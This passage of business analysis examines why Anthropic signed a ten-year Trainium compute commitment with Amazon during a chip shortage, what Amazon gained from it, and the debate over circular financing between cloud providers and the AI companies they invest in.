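SpaceX probably did more than Amazon to get Anthropic through the shortage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Anthropic's bill for short-term compute that quarter was $5.0 billion, almost half of what it must spend with Amazon in an average year. The similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, SpaceX supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute that quarter.

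Compute is also cheaper under a long commitment than on short-term contracts. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted a multi-year contract, but Anthropic hasn't published how the price varies with length, so it doesn't explain why the company agreed to ten years instead of five. Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that short-term compute "typically" costs more, then changed the word to "currently" in the amended version, which suggests that the gap is unusually wide while chips are scarce. If so, the saving from a long contract depends partly on the industry-wide shortage, which could end well before 2036.

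The ten-year term may also have suited Anthropic by keeping the average yearly minimum low. A minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year, compared with almost $16 billion over seven. A cautious buyer might like a low yearly minimum with the chance of getting up to 5 GW. This is only a guess, because Amazon might have accepted a smaller total for a shorter contract.

The shortage may have made the terms stricter for Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft gave Anthropic the right to cancel undelivered capacity, but Google and Amazon apparently did not do so in March and April 2026. This would make sense if Anthropic had less bargaining power by the spring. But Microsoft relies on other companies for some of its GPUs, so Anthropic may have had a particular reason to ask for the right in that deal.

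### Why Amazon

Anthropic had other reasons to buy from Amazon. It had already adapted Claude to Trainium and was running it on a million of the chips. According to Chen and Patel, Trainium has been proven for inference, so new Trainium chips could start serving customers with little engineering. But Anthropic also runs Claude on TPUs and GPUs, and the cost of adapting it to another chip is small at this scale. Its experience with Trainium made Amazon an obvious choice for an urgent order, but did not require Anthropic to sign for a decade.

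Sales were another attraction. Many companies already used Claude through Bedrock, and the agreement brought Anthropic's own developer platform to AWS as well. Burke thinks this makes Anthropic's distribution "functionally inseparable" from AWS, which seems too strong because Anthropic also sells Claude directly and through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon earns fees when it sells Claude, so it would probably have wanted the platform on AWS even without a 5 GW order. But more sales require more chips, and Anthropic said some of the new capacity would go to Bedrock.

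Amazon's money was probably the least important reason for the agreement. Financing brought Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Amazon's $10 billion was about 9% of that. Anthropic did not know in April that it would raise $65 billion in May, so Amazon's promise of up to $20 billion more may have mattered more then than it seems to now. Even so, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion in February.

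### What Amazon wanted

The agreement gives Amazon a large, long-term customer for Trainium. Designing a chip costs about the same however many Amazon makes, so a big order lowers the design cost per chip. Burke calls Anthropic a "demand anchor" that makes it less risky for Amazon to develop several generations of chips. Anthropic had just ordered more of Google's TPUs, and Amazon would have had a serious problem if Anthropic had moved its work to them, because most Trainium capacity was already going to Claude.

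Amazon also wanted contracted revenue. A cloud company's backlog is the business it has signed but not yet delivered, and investors watch it closely when the company spends as heavily on construction as Amazon does. Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. Sean describes such minimums as a floor under the backlog, because Anthropic can't easily reduce them.

The $100 billion that OpenAI added to its own AWS contract equals another 17% of the backlog. More than a third of the backlog seems to come from two young companies, whose ability to pay depends on continued growth. The minimum protects Amazon if Anthropic chooses to use fewer chips, but protects it much less if Anthropic can't pay.

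Amazon's third motive was its stake in Anthropic. The $8 billion it had invested was worth about $74 billion on paper by April, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on the stake, more than Anthropic's average minimum payment for a whole year. If extra chips help Anthropic grow, Amazon profits as a shareholder as well as a supplier.

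Amazon had all of these motives before the shortage began. They explain why it was willing to make such an agreement, but not why Anthropic accepted one in April.

### The dispute over circular financing

Critics object to suppliers investing in their own customers because the money can come back to the supplier as revenue and look like demand. In an invented example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computers. Running those computers costs the cloud company $6 billion. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything.

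The cloud company has spent $6 billion more than it received, and it owns shares that cost $10 billion. If the shares keep their value, it is $4 billion better off, as it reported, but if they become worthless, it has lost $6 billion.

A new contract can also raise the AI company's valuation, so the cloud company records a gain on shares it already owned. Of Amazon's $16.8 billion gain, $12.3 billion was a non-cash gain from revaluing its holdings after Anthropic's February funding round. Cape Fear Advisors note that an investor's gain of this kind can appear as a loss in the accounts of the company that issued the securities. This is why Anthropic could report a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 while its operating loss was $0.7 billion.

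The best reply is that Anthropic's customers pay enough to cover its compute. In the first nine months of 2026 it had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, not counting money from investors.

Some of the revenue may be circular, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both investors and customers. But Anthropic's five largest customers provided only about a quarter of its revenue. Without them, it would still have had about $25 billion, comfortably more than its compute bill.

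Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the February round, so outside investors also set the price that produced Amazon's gain. If SpaceX did receive the $5 billion for short-term compute, about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill went to a supplier that isn't known to have invested in Anthropic.

This reply is strongest for the compute Anthropic has already paid for. Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its revenue, although the ratio is lower than OpenAI's. 许 quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst who says OpenAI took on $1.4 trillion of commitments when its annualised revenue was $20 billion, while Anthropic had $500 billion of commitments and $80 billion of revenue. Those commitments are 70 times revenue for OpenAI and about 6 times for Anthropic. The analyst's figure for Anthropic leaves out many of its leases. Its total commitments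 are roughly $900 billion, or about 11 times revenue.

Williams estimates that Anthropic's revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup this spending. If revenue falls well short, Anthropic will have to pay more of its bills with investors' money, and the critics' description will fit better. Anthropic might then struggle to pay Amazon for its chips just as Amazon's shares in Anthropic were losing value.
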